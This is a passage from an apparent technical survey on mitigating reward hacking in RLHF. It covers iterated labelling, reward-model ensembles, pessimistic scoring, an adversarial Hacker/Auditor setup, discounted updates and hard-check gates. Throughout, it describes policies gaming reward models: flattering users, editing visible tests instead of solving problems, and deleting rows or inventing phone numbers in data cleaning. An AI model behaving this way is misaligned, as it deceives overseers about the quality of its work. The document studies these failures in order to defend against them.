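Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested step 5 over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers then retrained a much smaller proxy and optimised a policy against it. Every 300 training steps, they checked the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions, far more than human auditors could check.

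Fresh labels helped a great deal. Above a KL divergence of about 200, the first round's policy had fallen to negative gold scores, while policies in later rounds stayed above zero. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The most reliable method was to pool the labels from every round and restart the policy from its original version each time. Training the reward model on only the newest labels worked less well, probably because it had less data. Continuing from the previous round's policy was worse still when that policy had already overoptimised. In rounds three and four, the continued policy's average gold score never rose above zero, even though the reward model had improved. A cleaning team should therefore keep its original policy and all its old labels.

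More rounds of labelling can't remove an error that the labellers keep making. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots.

### Several reward models instead of one

If five reward models make different mistakes, an exploit that fools one of them may not fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same labels with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. Here is how the three methods would treat two cleaned tables:

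| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound repair | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Exploit of one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |

The average prefers the exploit, while the two cautious methods prefer the sound repair.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model as the judge and, in some experiments, flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-$n$, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and 75% when they were noisy. Neither cautious method showed overoptimisation, even when choosing from 12,500 answers, but the plain average overoptimised with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods still needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

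Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after testing ensembles on human labels. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy:

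| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Even in the most varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in one human-labelled dataset were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. On the summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length.

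Averaging an ensemble of reward models helps less when the models share errors. In the earlier example, where quality and error had equal variance, quality accounted for half of a high score. Averaging five models with independent errors raises that share to 83%. If the models have half of their error variance in common, averaging five raises it to only 63%, and adding more models can't raise it above 67%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for policies, showing that a large ensemble leads to the policy that is best under its members' shared bias. So if none of a data-cleaning team's five reward models has access to the original table, all five may reward a policy for deleting difficult rows.

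### Lowering uncertain scores

Pessimistic scoring lowers the reward for results that the reward model may have misjudged. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) writes one version as

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

where the average covers the scores that a result might deserve. With $\beta = 1$, a table that might deserve 0 or 4 with equal probability gets 0.67 instead of 2. A table that certainly deserves 1 would beat it.

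*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses an answer's unfamiliarity as a substitute for an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. The researchers trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, then subtracted the network's prediction error from the reward. The error is large for unusual answers, which the reward model is most likely to score wrongly. On a set of school mathematics problems, choosing the best answer with the reward model alone gave a peak accuracy of 79.3%, which fell to 71.5% when the number of answers to choose from rose to 512. With the prediction error subtracted, accuracy was 81.1%.

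However, choosing the most familiar answer without the reward model gave 80.3%, so the reward model added very little. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, familiarity alone scored 22.1%, the combination 11.0% and the reward model alone 1.7%. These results support avoiding unusual answers when the reward model is poor, but they are weaker evidence for doing so when it is good. In data cleaning, the same penalty could discourage a correct but rare repair.

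*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward model itself. The method repeatedly finds the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowers their scores relative to ordinary answers, while requiring the model to keep predicting the human choices. With best-of-$n$, the share of summaries that beat human-written ones rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. A policy trained on this reward without a KL penalty still produced good summaries.

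### Training an auditor to recognise exploits

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a policy, the Hacker, to exploit a fixed reward model. The Hacker's reward increased with the reward model's score and decreased when a second model, the Auditor, flagged a likely exploit. The Auditor took the reward model's internal activity as input and learned to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from answers that people had preferred.

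Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers might really be good, so the researchers had to choose which ones to treat as exploits. For each prompt, they compared the reward model's internal activity on the preferred and rejected answers. They counted a Hacker answer as a likely exploit if it scored higher than the preferred answer but its activity differed from the rejected answer's in a different direction than the preferred answer's did.

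After this contest, they trained a new policy with the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's probability that an answer is genuine. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer at 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward and one at 0.2 keeps 4%. The scores must be positive for this to work, because multiplying a negative score by a small number raises it. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a team would have to rescale them first.

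The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Flattery is the rate of giving in to a user who wrongly disagrees, and gaming means fixing the visible tests instead of solving the programming problem:

| Training | Flattery | Helpfulness | Gaming | Passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
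| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| With the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The last two rows use the same Hacker, so the difference between them comes from using the Auditor during training instead of retraining the reward model once. Even with the Auditor, there was far more gaming than before reinforcement learning.

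An Auditor trained on flattery roughly halved the length of padded answers in another task, but it lowered gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%. A cleaning team would therefore need a Hacker that works on tables. Beigi and colleagues note that their method may miss faults in the human labels. If people preferred invented phone numbers, the Auditor's examples of genuine work would include them.

### Discounting fragile updates

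In GRPO and similar methods, the difference between an answer's score and its group's average is called the advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A small error in the reward model can flip the advantage's sign and push the policy in the wrong direction.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out how easily each sign could flip. A reward model usually turns an answer into a list of internal features $h$, then multiplies them by a list of weights $w$ and adds them up. If $\bar h$ is the group's average, the advantage is $A = w \cdot (h - \bar h)$. Changing $w$ by a distance of $\epsilon$ can change $A$ by at most $\epsilon\lVert h - \bar h\rVert$, so the smallest change that could flip the sign is

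$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h - \bar h\rVert}$$

The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta$. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, but their features are 1 and 4 units from the average, which makes $\Delta$ 0.5 for the first and 0.125 for the second. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first answer's update keeps 80% of its size and the second's keeps 20%. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the first keeps 60% and the second reverses direction. The researchers reset $\epsilon$ for every batch so that a chosen fraction of the updates reversed.

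They trained policies against proxies and measured how often a stronger model preferred the results to reference answers written by people:

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | Discounted updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
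| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

The method took almost no extra computing time and helped most when the reward model was small or had few labels. With a very weak KL penalty, quality collapsed with or without the method. The researchers used the stronger model to choose the settings for every method, so a team would need human audits for that step. Because the method tests only small errors, a reward model that is confidently wrong about deleted rows could still pass.

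### Hard checks as gates

A program can check some requirements for a cleaned table without learning anything: the format is valid, no row has disappeared, and every new value appears in a named source. These checks work best as gates. Let $c$ be 1 if a table passes all of them and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be the learned score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The reward is then

$$R = c\,(1 + s)$$

Every failing table gets 0, and the learned score ranks the rest. The added 1 keeps even a poorly rated passing table well ahead of every failing one.

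Adding the checks as another weighted term, $R = wc + s$, would still reward a failing table for a high learned score. The designer would again have to choose a weight, and the safe choice depends on how hard the task is. Suppose an honest search finds a traceable phone number with probability $\rho$, while inventing one always earns the full learned score of 1. In the simplest case, where no attempt earns both rewards, searching earns $\rho w$ on average and inventing earns 1. With $w = 2$, searching earns more than inventing if it succeeds 90% of the time, but less if it succeeds 30% of the time. Under a gate, inventing a number earns nothing, so searching earns more on average whenever it has any chance of success.

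*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this argument and tests it on mathematics and programming. When the rewards for a correct answer and a short answer were added together, a model learned to give brief wrong guesses. Lowering the weight on brevity only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed at another. With Qwen3-4B, at least one of four attempts was correct 22.0% of the time when the rewards were summed, and 58.1% of the time when brevity counted only for correct answers. The model trained with the second method also gave answers 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone.

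Those extra rewards were simple rules, whereas *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gated a learned score. A bug fix earned a reward only if it passed the program's tests, and the reward was a second model's estimate of the probability that a person had written the fix. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as human ones. Adding the test result and the learned score instead of multiplying them made little difference on this task, but a large difference on a number puzzle where a deliberately flawed checker made cheating easy. In *SAIL-RL* (2025), a product beat a sum by 2.3 to 3.3 points on three benchmarks.

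Gates are less suitable for learned scores. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tried giving a length reward only to answers that a reward model scored above a threshold. Training became unstable and the answers became too short. Multiplying the length reward by the score worked better. This is a reason to use gates only for clear yes-or-no requirements.

A gate also provides no guidance if the policy almost never passes it. If 1% of attempts pass and training compares them in groups of eight, 92% of the groups contain no success. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), which recommends gating over re-tuning weights, suggests starting with supervised examples, giving partial credit or beginning with easier tasks. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) uses the learned score to rank failures too, but keeps passing and failing answers in separate ranges. Those ranges need to be far apart, or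 well-presented failures become worth pursuing again.

For data cleaning, the team has to word the checks carefully. A ban on deleting rows would also stop the policy from removing duplicates, so the rule should allow deleting a row when a matching record remains. A policy could satisfy the source check by citing a phone number that belongs to another customer with the same name. An untouched table with a valid format passes all three checks, so the learned score still has to distinguish a good repair from doing nothing.
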